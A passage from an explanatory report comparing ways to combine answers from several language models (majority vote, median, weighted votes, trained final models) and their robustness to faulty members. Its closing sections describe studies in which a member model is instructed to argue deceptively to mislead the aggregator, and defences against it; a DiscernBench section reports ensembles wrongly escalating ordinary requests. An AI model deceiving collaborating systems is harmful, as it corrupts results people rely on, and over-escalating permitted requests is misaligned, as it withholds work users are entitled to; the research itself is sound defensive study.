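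An operator can also fit the weights directly to results. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, search for the weights that get the most practice problems right when each model answers a very large number of times. On a 2025 mathematics competition, one small model answering this many times scored 90.0%, another scored 73.0%, and the two together scored 93.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain over the better model is one problem, but it shows that a much weaker model can contribute. To save computation, their method draws answers one by one and stops when the leading answer is very likely to stay in front. It may stop after three matching answers on an easy problem and continue much longer on a hard one.

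### A table of answer patterns

Log-odds weights still assume that members make errors independently. If five members that are each right 60% of the time always make the same mistakes, their combined weight should be 0.41, but the rule gives them 2.03. Turkmen and colleagues avoid this assumption by using a lookup table with one row for each possible pattern of answers, or 2^k rows for k members and two labels. Using questions with known answers, the program counts how often each label was right for each pattern, then adds one to every count. For a new question, it finds the row that matches the members' answers and returns the label with the higher count.

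For example, the row for "A and B answer true, C answers false" might contain 30 questions where "true" was right and 50 where "false" was. The rule then returns "false", against the majority, because A and B have often made this mistake together. To find A's influence, an outsider looks up the row where only A's answer differs.

The table grows too fast for large ensembles. Turkmen and colleagues had about 6,700 medical questions to fill it. Five members can produce 32 patterns, which leaves an average of about 210 questions per row, but twelve can produce 4,096, which leaves fewer than two. If the table has no examples of a pattern, the two counts tie at zero and their program returns "true" by default. The error rate was lowest, at 16.3%, with five well-chosen members, and rose when they used all twelve. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong on about 16.9% of the questions, so even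 this flexible rule was only slightly better. For ensembles of the most accurate models, log-odds weights did about as well as the table.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

Operators often lack questions with known answers from which to estimate each member's error rates. The classic solution is the Dawid-Skene method, from 1979. It first treats the majority's labels as provisional answers and estimates how often each member gives each label when a particular label is right. It then uses these rates to calculate the probability of every label for every question, re-estimates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

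The Dawid-Skene method assumes that errors are independent once the right label is known, and Gorbett and colleagues note that this assumption fails exactly when models share errors. If most members make the same mistake, the method's provisional answers contain it, and a member that avoids it looks unreliable. In Kohli's experiments, neither Dawid-Skene nor weighting by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual vote and one whose members err independently, even with access to the correct answers. De-Marcos and colleagues chose a plain majority vote partly because earlier research had found it more accurate than Dawid-Skene for groups of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

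Ai and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in October 2025, estimate reliability from how often pairs of members agree. The idea is easiest to follow with two labels. If members i and j err independently and have accuracies x_i and x_j, they agree with probability

x_i·x_j + (1 − x_i)(1 − x_j)

Suppose that A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies fits these three rates, with A right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%. With more than three members, there are more agreement rates than accuracies to estimate, so the program finds the best-fitting accuracies, then applies the log-odds weights.

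Shared errors distort these estimates too. If A and B are as accurate as before but make more of their mistakes together, so that they agree on 84% of questions, the equations give an accuracy of 98% for A instead of 90%.

The second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, does not require knowing how accurate each member is. For each label, it takes the number of votes and subtracts the number that would have been predicted from the other members' answers if those answers had been different. In one example, two members are always right and two guess between two labels. When both guessers choose the wrong label, the vote is tied at two each. The rule picks the right label because the first two members always agree with each other, while the guessers agree with any other member only half of the time. But two copies of one guessing model would also always agree with each other, and the rule would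 favour them in the same way.

The table shows results for four models from 2024. It includes the best single model for reference, because an operator could not have identified that model without knowing the correct answers.

| Test | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Weights from estimated accuracies | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies people prefer | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
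| General knowledge | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| Who will leave a health programme | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

Across 16 combinations of models on the three tests, the estimated weights beat the majority vote in 47 of 48 cases, though the gains are small. A member's weight depends on every answer in the collection, so an outsider needs the full table of answers to recompute a single decision.

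### Niimi's two studies

Niimi tested the median on two sets of 1,000 restaurant reviews. The first study compared five runs of Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, with one run of the 70-billion-parameter version. RMSE, the square root of the average squared error in stars, gives more weight to large errors.

| System | RMSE | Accuracy | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, 8B | 0.562 | 0.749 | 5.4 |
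| Median of five runs, 8B | 0.424 | 0.778 | 27.2 |
| One run, 70B | 0.521 | 0.779 | 64.9 |

The median of the small model's ratings was as accurate as the large model's single rating, had a smaller error, and took less than half the time. Niimi didn't test an ensemble of the large model, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition and how much model size still mattered.

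The reported RMSE of 0.424 is too low if every median was a whole number of stars. Each of the 222 wrong ratings would then be off by at least one star, and the RMSE would be at least √0.222, or 0.471. The reported figure is possible if at least 56 medians ended in a half, which can happen because Niimi leaves out invalid replies, such as a word instead of a digit, and the median of the four remaining ratings may fall between two stars. Niimi doesn't report how often this happened. Even an RMSE of 0.471 would be below the large model's 0.521.

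The second study, which gave each of the five members a different sample review, also examined whether disagreement among them predicts errors. Niimi grouped the reviews by how many different ratings they received and calculated each group's F1 score. For each rating, F1 combines the share of reviews given that rating that deserved it with the share of reviews deserving that rating that received it. A perfect score is 1.

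| Different ratings among the five members | Reviews | F1 of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all agree) | 225 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 328 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 427 | 0.684 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.550 |

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, and it requires no extra data because the ratings are already in the record. Niimi suggests using it to send doubtful cases to a person. The last group has only 20 reviews, so its score is imprecise, but the decline over the first three groups is clear.

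The threshold for sending a review to a person is harder to choose. Sending every review without full agreement would mean checking 775 out of 1,000, while sending only those with three or more different ratings would mean checking 447. Much of the disagreement may come from one member that was right only 27.5% of the time. The number of different ratings is also a crude measure of disagreement, since 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 and 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 both count as two.

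Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. De-Marcos and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is what chance would produce.

| Task | Agreement among 11 models | F1 of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Type of encyclopaedia entry | 0.928 | 0.985 |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| News topic | 0.902 | 0.874 |
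| Reason for a citation | 0.681 | 0.791 |

The low agreement on citations correctly indicated that the task was difficult. But the models agreed almost as much on news topics as on film reviews, and their vote was considerably less accurate on news topics. The models apparently labelled some topics the same way as each other but differently from the official labels.

Even unanimous answers can be wrong fairly often. In Kohli's first test, all nine models agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent models would have been right on 99.99%. Agreement among repeated runs of one model can be even less reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from many set-ups. In one set of results on graduate-level science questions, the answers agreed strongly in 77% of cases, but the agreed answer was wrong in 48%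 of those.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. An operator asks each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, but the check misses cases where both accept only the false claim. In the models' text answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

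### What a fixed rule leaves out

Voting uses the members' answers but not their reasons. If four of seven members miss the sarcasm in "Great, another quarter of record losses" and answer "positive", the vote returns "positive", even if another member explained the sarcasm correctly. A final model could act on that explanation, or on a calculation error that one member points out in the others' work. A fixed rule gives the member that found the error one vote, or a weight based on its past accuracy.

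Free text is a bigger obstacle to majority voting, because five paragraphs about a song will almost never match word for word. Having a language model first reduce each paragraph to a label reintroduces a step that nobody can recompute, although a reader can check each label against its text.

Formulas can combine some answers more complex than a single label. In *Majority Rules*, Kamen and Kamen (2025) combine the sets of topics that models assign to a text. In one version, a topic's score is the share of models that chose it, multiplied by values from 0 to 1 for its specificity and its closeness to the other models' topics. A topic that 7 of 10 models chose, with values of 0.75 for specificity and 0.8 for closeness, scores 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.42. The program keeps topics that score above a set threshold.

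The choice of rule also affects the result. For ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 1.8, the median is 2, and a majority vote gives 1 if ties go to the lower number. An operator who picks the rule after seeing the answers can influence the decision even though the calculation is traceable, so the operator should record the rule before the members run.

A fixed rule also doesn't show how each member reached its answer. In Niimi's experiments, each member returned only a single digit, so a customer who disputed the rating would learn exactly how the five digits were combined, but not how the model had derived them from the review.

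## Accuracy of a final model and of a fixed rule on the same answers

Unlike a vote, a final model can use the members' reasons, so we might expect it to be more accurate. A fair test gives both methods the same answers, because otherwise one method could do better simply by having better members.

The two methods should also use about the same amount of compute. Seven members and a final model take eight runs, so the vote they are compared with should have eight members. The number of runs is only a rough measure of compute, since the final model takes all the members' answers as input but may write a shorter reply than they do.

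The final model should also answer the questions without seeing the members' answers. If it is right 80% of the time alone and 78% with the members' answers, there is no reason to run the ensemble, even if a vote among the members is right only 70% of the time.

### Beating the vote but not the final model alone

Something similar happened in a November 2026 test, *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026). It gave models requests from a supervisor or colleague in fields such as aviation and emergency management. The models had to cooperate, refuse or escalate the decision to a higher authority. The test used 600 situations based on incident reports, each in four versions that varied the pressure on the model, for example by making the request urgent.

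The ensemble had three members. The first checked whether the request broke a policy, the second looked for hidden harm, and the third considered whether somebody more senior had to approve it. If they disagreed, each could revise its reply after reading the others. A final model then decided. In each test, a single model filled all four roles. The last column gives the final model's lead, in percentage points, over a majority vote on the cases where the members disagreed.

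| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with three members | Lead over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2% | 55.4% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.3% | 66.8% | 12.3 |
| Phi-4 | 68.9% | 59.9% | 9.3 |
| Mistral Small | 63.4% | 57.4% | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 59.5% | 48.0% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 49.9% | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.3% | 53.3% | 42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.8% | 53.2% | 1.0 |

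The final model was more accurate than the vote in every comparison, but six of the eight models did better answering alone. Only the two weakest models gained from the ensemble. The final model's largest lead over the vote, 42.3 points, was mostly because the vote was right in only 28% of the disputed cases.

On average, the ensembles wrongly escalated 28.3% of the cases that called for cooperation or refusal, while the models alone escalated 3.8%. Each member looked for one reason not to cooperate, and the final models often acted on a single warning. Mistral Small followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time, but a lone recommendation to cooperate only 0.2% of the time. This looks more like a preference for one label than a comparison of the members' reasons. Sheshanarayana and Magar also found that a majority vote would have escalated less often with most of the models.

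### Forty members and three tests

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed recent comparison in May 2026. They gave each of eight models five different instructions, which produced 40 ensemble members. The tests were AIME, competition mathematics problems that they turned into five-option questions; CLadder, yes-or-no questions about cause and effect; and MMLU-Pro, expert-level multiple-choice questions. They tried two final models, Aya Expanse and AceReason, with several ways of choosing the members.

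The next table shows the highest score for each method. The votes use log-odds weights based on the members' past accuracy.

| Test | Weighted vote | Final model with members | Same final model alone | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 64.4% | 71.4% | 23–27% | 50.4% |
| CLadder | 81.6% | 81.2% | 69–73% | 80.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.2% | 76.5% | 51–54% | 65.7% |

The final models scored far higher with the members' answers than without them, so the ensemble clearly helped here. The vote did about as well as the final models on CLadder, slightly worse on MMLU-Pro and seven points worse on AIME. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the members' written reasoning contains useful information that their labels do not.

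However, the two methods did not use the same answers. The best vote pooled all 40 answers on AIME and MMLU-Pro, and eight on CLadder. The best final models read three to five answers from members that the researchers had selected. Some of the researchers' other results use matching sets of answers, which allows a fairer comparison. In each pair below, the weighted vote comes first and the final model second.

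| Answers given to both methods | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 64.4% / 65.8% | 81.4% / 80.1% | 76.2% / 72.4% |
| The most accurate member from each of the eight models | 59.7% / 58.0% | 81.6% / 75.7% | 74.0% / 73.7% |
| Five members from the most accurate model | 58.0% / 34.9% | 80.5% / 78.6% | 73.7% / 72.2% |

The final model was more accurate than the weighted vote in only one of the nine comparisons. It was more accurate than an equal vote in three, but the weighted vote is the better comparison because the final model's prompt stated each member's accuracy.

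The match isn't perfect. The researchers had to shorten the answers to fit 40 of them into one prompt. For the last row, the vote took the best model for each of the five instructions, which, judging by the individual scores, was always the same one. Two runs of the same AIME set-up differed by up to 1.4 points, so small differences mean little, but the 23-point gap on AIME is much too large to be chance. Each of the five members was right 46% to 50% of the time, but Aya was right only 35% of the time after reading their answers.

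The final model's lead on AIME therefore depended on choosing the right members for it. The 71.4% score came from three members and was the highest from ten selection methods, so it probably includes some luck, although another method reached 71.0%. Zhang and colleagues did not run a similar search for the best members for a vote.

A well-chosen stacked ensemble with three members needs only four runs per question, compared with 40 for the large vote. A vote among five members reached only 58.0% on AIME.

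Choosing the wrong final model greatly reduced accuracy. The ensemble never exceeded 53.8% on AIME when AceReason replaced Aya as the final model, and it never exceeded 52.4% on MMLU-Pro, almost 24 points below the vote, when Aya replaced AceReason. Aya was the weakest of the eight models on AIME when it answered alone, so an operator could not have guessed that it would be the better final model there without testing on questions with known answers.

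### Training a final model

The final models in these experiments relied on a prompt, but researchers can also train a model to combine answers. *The Majority is not always right*, from September 2025, describes one such experiment. The researchers took about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers and had Qwen3 1.7B, a small Alibaba model, solve each one 128 times. They divided the solutions to each problem into 16 sets of eight. The final model, which started as a copy of Qwen3 1.7B, read a problem with one set of solutions and wrote its own solution. It earned a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not. Training then made the kinds of replies that earned rewards more likely.

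If the most frequent answer is usually right in the training examples, a final model can earn most of the rewards by copying it. So the researchers kept all the sets of answers in which the most frequent answer was wrong and added half as many in which it was right. On the 2024 AIME problems, training on this mixture raised the final model's score from 63.6% to 70.7%. Training on every set raised it only to 66.2%, and training only on sets in which the most frequent answer was wrong raised it to 64.2%.

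The table shows the results on four competitions of 30 problems each. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote among eight | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Final model, prompted only | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Final model, trained | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
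| At least one of the eight is right | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Without training, the final model scored lower than the vote on two competitions and higher by about a point or less on the others. The trained model scored higher than the vote on all four, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. The last row shows the score of a method that always picks a correct solution when there is one. The trained model closed between 27% and 57% of the gap between the vote and that score.

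The comparison is also fair in the number of tokens generated. Members' solutions averaged 10,000 to 11,000 tokens and the final model's replies averaged 3,000 to 3,800, so adding the final model took fewer tokens than adding a ninth member would have. On three of the four competitions, the trained final model with eight solutions beat a vote among sixteen. Extra training data doesn't explain the gain either. When the researchers trained the solving model on the same problems, its solo scores changed by between −1.1 and +4.7 points and stayed well below the final model's.

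The final model beat the vote even when it combined solutions from a stronger model. Given eight solutions from Qwen3 8B, it scored 53.0% on HMMT 2024, compared with 44.6% for the vote, and 60.7% on HMMT 2025, compared with 56.4%. On the two AIME sets, where the vote was already right about 80% of the time, it gained only about one point over the vote. In contrast, Li and colleagues' untrained final model lowered the score when it combined a specialist's answers.

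One of the paper's largest gains is misleading. When the members answered without reasoning first, their vote scored 18.1% on AIME 2024 and the trained final model scored 30.0%. But the same small model scored 50.9% when it reasoned through the problems on its own, so an operator would have done better to drop the members and let the model reason.

### Recovering a correct minority

The trained model outperformed the vote by the most when few of the eight solutions gave even the most common answer. When most of the solutions agreed, the two methods were about equally accurate. A trained final model is therefore most useful on hard questions that divide the members.

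In one published example, the task was to count the amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents that can be paid with the fewest possible coins by always taking the largest coin that fits. The coins were worth 1, 10 and 25 cents. Only one of the eight solutions was correct. It counted 390 amounts for which the method fails, which leaves 610. The final model compared this solution with the others, one of which gave 950, and returned 610. A majority vote could have returned 610 only by winning a tie.

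The correct answer came from a member, but the final model's written explanation is wrong. According to the explanation, when the method fails, the amount left after the 25-cent coins could be paid with fewer 10-cent and 1-cent coins. But for 30 cents, the five cents left over still take five 1-cent coins. The method fails there because three 10-cent coins are fewer than one 25-cent coin and five 1-cent coins.

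In another example, none of the eight solutions was correct. The final model calculated the area of a region in space as 510, while the members' answers included 15, 28 and 508. It considered switching to 508 and wrote that it wasn't sure, but kept 510, which was correct. No rule that returns a member's answer could have produced that result. The result is also hard to trace, since the members may have supplied useful steps without reaching it themselves.

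More recent systems also train other parts of the process. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, point out that members normally get no signal that another model will combine their solutions, and so tend to repeat each other. Their system, ParaGator, rewards a group of solutions for containing at least one correct answer, which encourages the members to try different approaches, and rewards the final model for giving a correct answer. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on competition mathematics and science problems.

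*SPIRAL* (2026) trains a single model both to produce solutions and to combine them. The model is meant to recognise when no solution is promising and start again. This could let it correctly answer questions that every member gets wrong, but the result might then not draw on the members' answers at all, and a reader could not tell this from the stored answers.

### Forecasts

Members that predict events return probabilities, which are easy to average. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared averages with several kinds of final model on 498 questions about future events. The ten members were runs of the same system, and each searched the news independently and gave a probability.

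They measured accuracy with the Brier score. If p is the forecast and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is

(p − o)²

and the system's score is the average over all questions. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores 0.09. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model selects one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
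| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Model reads the forecasts and gives its own | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Model runs new searches, with the mean as a fallback | 0.1125 |
| Mean adjusted by a fixed formula | 0.1076 |

A final model that only read the forecasts did worse than their plain mean. Alur and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that the models gave too much weight to outliers. In a mean of ten forecasts, an unusual forecast has a weight of exactly one tenth, however persuasive its reasons are.

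The model that beat the mean identified points on which the members disagreed, searched for evidence about them, and gave a new forecast with a level of confidence. The system used the new forecast only if the confidence was high, and otherwise kept the mean. The improvement was small, at 0.0015, slightly less than the difference between two measurements of the score for a single random forecast (0.1182 and 0.1199). Only the model had the extra evidence, so the result doesn't show that a final model combines existing forecasts better than a formula does.

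A simple formula improved the mean much more. Language models tend to give cautious probabilities that are too close to 0.5, so Alur and colleagues moved the mean, p, away from the middle:

log( p_new / (1 − p_new) ) = √3 × log( p / (1 − p) )

The formula changes a mean of 0.70 to 0.81 and a mean of 0.30 to 0.19. Its factor of √3 comes from earlier research and was not fitted to these questions. Anyone with the ten forecasts can repeat the calculation. The complete system, which includes both the searching model and the formula, has the same reported score of 0.1076, so it is unclear how much the searching model adds beyond the formula.

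The best kind of average depends on the data. The mean and the median did almost equally well here, but Douven found in 2026 that the mean did better than the median on a set of forecasts that were spread out rather than clustered near 0 and 1.

### Xing's comparison

Older results for the financial sentiment system favour the final model more strongly. Xing compared five systems in 18 experiments, one for each pairing of three language models with six collections of messages. By F1, the stacked ensemble of specialised members was best in 12 experiments and a vote among identical members in three. The other three systems were best in one each: a vote among the specialised members, a single run, and a design in which identical members read each other's replies before a final model decided. By accuracy, the stacked ensemble was best in 11 experiments, the specialised vote in three and the identical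 vote in two. Both votes were missing from two experiments.

The accuracy figures for GPT-3.5 show where the advantage came from.

| System | Financial news | Stock posts | Crypto posts | Online posts | News headlines | FinEntity news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 78.6% | 67.6% | 85.3% | 90.5% | 68.0% | 55.8% |
| Identical members, vote | 72.2% | 68.6% | 86.3% | 87.8% | 74.1% | 68.5% |
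| Identical members, final model | 69.8% | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 69.7% | 56.5% |
| Specialised members, vote | 65.1% | 69.4% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 40.6% | 42.4% |
| Specialised members, final model | 81.3% | 70.0% | 90.9% | 95.1% | 78.2% | 61.8% |

With identical members, the final model beat the vote by less than one point on three collections and lost by 2.4 to 12 points on the other three. It had a clear advantage only with specialised members. The comparison with specialised members is a weak test of voting, because each member concentrates on one aspect of the message but casts a full vote on the whole message. For example, the member that looks for sarcasm has nothing special to contribute when the message is a plain headline.

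A final model can take into account what each member was looking for, but so could a better fixed rule. For example, a combiner trained by Wolpert's method could learn when to rely on the sarcasm member. Xing concludes that voting is not a good way to combine members, but tested only equally weighted votes.

The stacked ensemble was sometimes less accurate than the plain vote, however. On the FinEntity news, the plain vote among identical members scored 68.5% and the stacked ensemble 61.8%. With Llama 3 on the crypto posts, the plain vote scored 81.5%, a single run 78.3% and the stacked ensemble 71.9%.

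Some baseline scores look odd. On financial news, GPT-3.5 was six points less accurate when identical members voted than when it ran once. Repeating a prompt and taking the most common label rarely lowers accuracy that much, so the vote and the single run may have used different prompts.

Other figures are inconsistent. On financial news, the stacked ensemble built on Llama 3 has an accuracy of 68.48% and an F1 of 84.31%. Xing calculated F1 separately for the three labels and averaged the results. At that accuracy, and with the published number of messages in each class, the average could be at most about 76%, and only if every error were a neutral message labelled positive. On news headlines, the specialised vote with GPT-3.5 has an accuracy of 40.56% and an F1 of 64.96%, but the highest possible F1 at that accuracy is about 45%. At least one number in each pair must be wrong or come from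 a different calculation. The second pair matters more here because it includes one of the lowest scores for voting in the table.

The main result held when Xing replaced GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4o. On financial news, the stacked ensemble scored 88.3%, a single run 74.6%, the identical vote 72.8% and the specialised vote 63.0%. A final model can therefore be very useful when members have deliberately narrow tasks, but *DiscernBench* found the opposite for most models with a similar design, so operators have to test their own ensemble against a single run.

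### Tasks that justify a final model

A vote is a better default than a final model when all the ensemble's members do the same task and there are only a few allowed labels. Given the same answers, untrained final models are rarely more accurate than a weighted vote, and a small gain in accuracy hardly justifies a decision that nobody can recompute. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) treats simple voting as a transparent baseline and advises researchers to test any other rule on their own data.

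If the members share an error, adding a different kind of member may help more than changing how the answers are combined. In the same study, all five of the best language models misclassified some of the same documents. A smaller program trained on labelled documents classified more than half of these correctly in one category, but only one of 44 in another.

A trained final model is easiest to justify on difficult problems whose solutions a reader can check. It recovers some correct answers that only a minority of members gave, and if it writes out a full solution, a mathematician can verify it without knowing which member's answer it drew on. A customer who disputes a rating has no comparable way to check it, so being able to trace the decision matters more for ratings than for mathematical solutions.

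When the answers are probabilities, an average with a fixed correction is hard to improve on. A final model is worth considering if it gathers new evidence, and operators should compare it with an average of ensemble members that had the same number of searches.

Many tasks don't allow a vote. *KARL* (2026) recommends voting when answers fall into distinct classes, such as names or numbers, and otherwise using a model that reads all the attempts. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), an entry in a biomedical question-answering competition, replaced its majority vote with a judging model because a judge can penalise claims that the retrieved documents don't support and can combine details that different members found.

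For a long report, selecting one member's report unchanged is easier to trace but loses anything useful in the others. A final model can combine the reports, but it may not receive enough information to do this well. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that a final model given only the finished answers cannot use the evidence the members collected. If two reports disagree about a date, the final model has to choose between them without the documents either member found.

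## How a faulty or dishonest member affects each scheme

Suppose five members rate a restaurant review that deserves a 5. Faulty or dishonest members return 1, and the rest return 5.

| Ratings | Majority vote | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |

As long as three members agree on 5, the other two cannot change the vote or the median. The mean shifts with the first bad rating, but its error grows gradually, and with three bad members it is closer to the right rating than the vote or the median.

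The vote's guarantee holds only if the honest members agree. If three honest members return 3, 4 and 5 and two bad members both return 1, then 1 wins the vote, while the median is 3. Because only two members are bad, the three lowest ratings and the three highest must each include an honest one. The median belongs to both groups, so it always lies between the lowest and highest honest ratings.

Weighting the votes can weaken the guarantee, because a weighted vote is safe only if the honest members agree and hold more than half of the total weight. In the earlier group of six, the weighted vote always followed the strongest member, so if that member were faulty, it would still decide every result. Weights based on the members' stated confidence are riskier still. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that picking the most confident answer assumes that bad members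 report their confidence honestly.

Most faults are probably not deliberate. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied panels of models that score a text on several criteria. Sometimes the program could not read a model's output and recorded zeros. This happened in 0.6% of cases on one test and 3.4% on another, and in 33% of cases for the smallest model on multilingual prompts.

If scores can be of any size, one bad model can shift the panel's mean by any amount, however large the panel. Rejecting scores outside the scale limits the damage. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, one of five members can move the mean by at most 0.8. A recommended alternative to the mean is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the models' sets of scores. Bad models can push it arbitrarily far only if they make up at least half of the panel. When the bad scores stayed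 within the scale but fell at its extremes, the geometric median beat the mean by about 19%. The mean is the better choice if the models are merely imprecise. No rule works once most members are bad, because they can imitate an honest majority.

### Why a final model has no such bound

A stacked ensemble doesn't limit how much one member's reply can change the result. The final model may follow one persuasive but wrong reply over four correct ones, or it may correctly reject four wrong replies.

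*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) gives an example of each outcome. In both, one member backed a false claim with invented research. On a simple subtraction problem, the final model mentioned the claim, called it irrelevant and gave the right number. On a gardening question, it presented the false claim as "recent research" and recommended a compromise between good and bad advice.

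A classical result on computers that exchange messages guarantees agreement only if fewer than a third of them are faulty, but some groups of language models tolerate more. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that networks of seven language-model agents often exceeded this limit, and that on school mathematics most network layouts coped with six malicious agents. An agent that can solve the problem itself has a reason to ignore the other six, whereas a vote has to count them. These were easy problems, however, and the result may not hold for harder ones.

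The effect of a faulty member also depends on the system's design. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) replaced one of three agents with one that deliberately answered expert-level questions wrongly. Accuracy fell by 2.86 points in a system that had learned which agents should communicate, and by 8.57 to 10 points in three other designs. These figures are consistent with a test of only 70 questions, which would mean that the first system lost two questions and the others lost six or seven.

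### One misleading member in Mixture-of-Agents

Wolf and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of deception in a stacked ensemble, using models from 2024. Three members answered first, three more read those answers and wrote their own, and a final model read the second set of answers.

One test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The researchers gave the honest members the passage and the correct option, and told them to argue for that option without naming it. The final model did not see the passage. The researchers created two kinds of misleading member. One received a wrong option marked as correct, so it was mistaken rather than dishonest. The other was also told to argue against the right option, even if the passage did not support its argument.

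The table shows the final model's accuracy with one misleading member in the second layer. In the last two rows, each member had only part of the passage.

| Final model | Passage | All honest | One mistaken member | One dishonest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Whole | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |
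| Llama 3.1 70B | Split | 97.2% | 93.2% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Split | 97.2% | 91.6% | 68.7% |

Two of the three second-layer members had been given the correct option, so a majority vote among them would have been right every time. That isn't a realistic measure of voting, but it means a vote would have avoided every loss in the table.

The worst case combined the split passage, Mixtral and a dishonest member that did not read the first layer's answers. Accuracy fell to 44.3% from a baseline that the paper gives as 92.8% in its main account and 97.2% in its full results. Removing the dishonest member raised accuracy to 89.4%, even though this also removed its part of the passage, so the misleading text did far more harm than the missing information.

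The position of the dishonest members mattered as much as their number. With the whole passage and Llama 3.1 70B as the final model, three dishonest members lowered accuracy to 64.2% when placed in the second layer and to 23.2% when placed in the first. In the second layer, they read honest answers first, which weakened their arguments. When they did not read those answers, accuracy fell to 9.0%. The first-layer result is more worrying because the second layer did not filter out the deception, even though all three of its members were honest and had the correct option.

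The other test, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses open-ended requests. The ensemble's win rate was 49.2% with honest members and 37.9% when the largest model in the second layer was misleading, slightly below the 38.1% that the final model, Llama 3.1 70B, scores alone. A weaker misleading model did less damage, lowering the rate from 48.3% to 43.8%. With two such members the rate was 38.1%, and with three it was 24.7%. A larger final model was clearly more robust on the reading test but barely more so here, where one misleading member lowered the rate by 6.2 points with the 8B model and by 4.5 points with both the 70B and the 405B.

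### Defences based on voting and filtering

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences. Three rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and let a program group similar texts.

- Drop-out and vote: the final model runs on each of the seven possible subsets of the three answers, and the most common result wins.
- Drop-out and cluster: a program sorts the seven results into two groups and discards the smaller, and the final model combines the rest.
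- Cluster and filter: the program sorts the three answers themselves, discards the smaller group and runs the final model once.
- Cluster and prompt: the final model receives all three answers and is told which group each belongs to.

| Defence, with one misleading member | Reading test (worst case) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 37.9% |
| Cluster and prompt | 55% | Not tested |
| Drop-out and vote | 61% | Not applicable |
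| Drop-out and cluster | 80% | 50.1% |
| Cluster and filter | 82% | 50.2% |

Both filters fully restored the win rate on AlpacaEval. Removing the smaller group helped much more than telling the final model about the groups, so the protection came mainly from that fixed step.

The researchers also worked out when drop-out and vote should succeed. Three of the seven subsets contain only honest answers, three mix honest and misleading ones, and one contains only the misleading answer. If the honest subsets always give the right result, the vote needs just one more. It fails only if all three mixed subsets fail, so

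chance of a correct vote = 1 − p³

where p is the chance that a mixed subset fails. With p at 0.56, the failure rate without a defence, the formula predicts 82%, well above the observed 61%. It assumes that the mixed subsets fail independently, but they all contain the same misleading text, so they probably tend to fail together.

Filtering discards an answer even when all three members are honest, because sorting three answers into two groups always leaves one alone. These tests could not show this drawback because each included a misleading member. If only one member is right, the filter may remove the correct answer.

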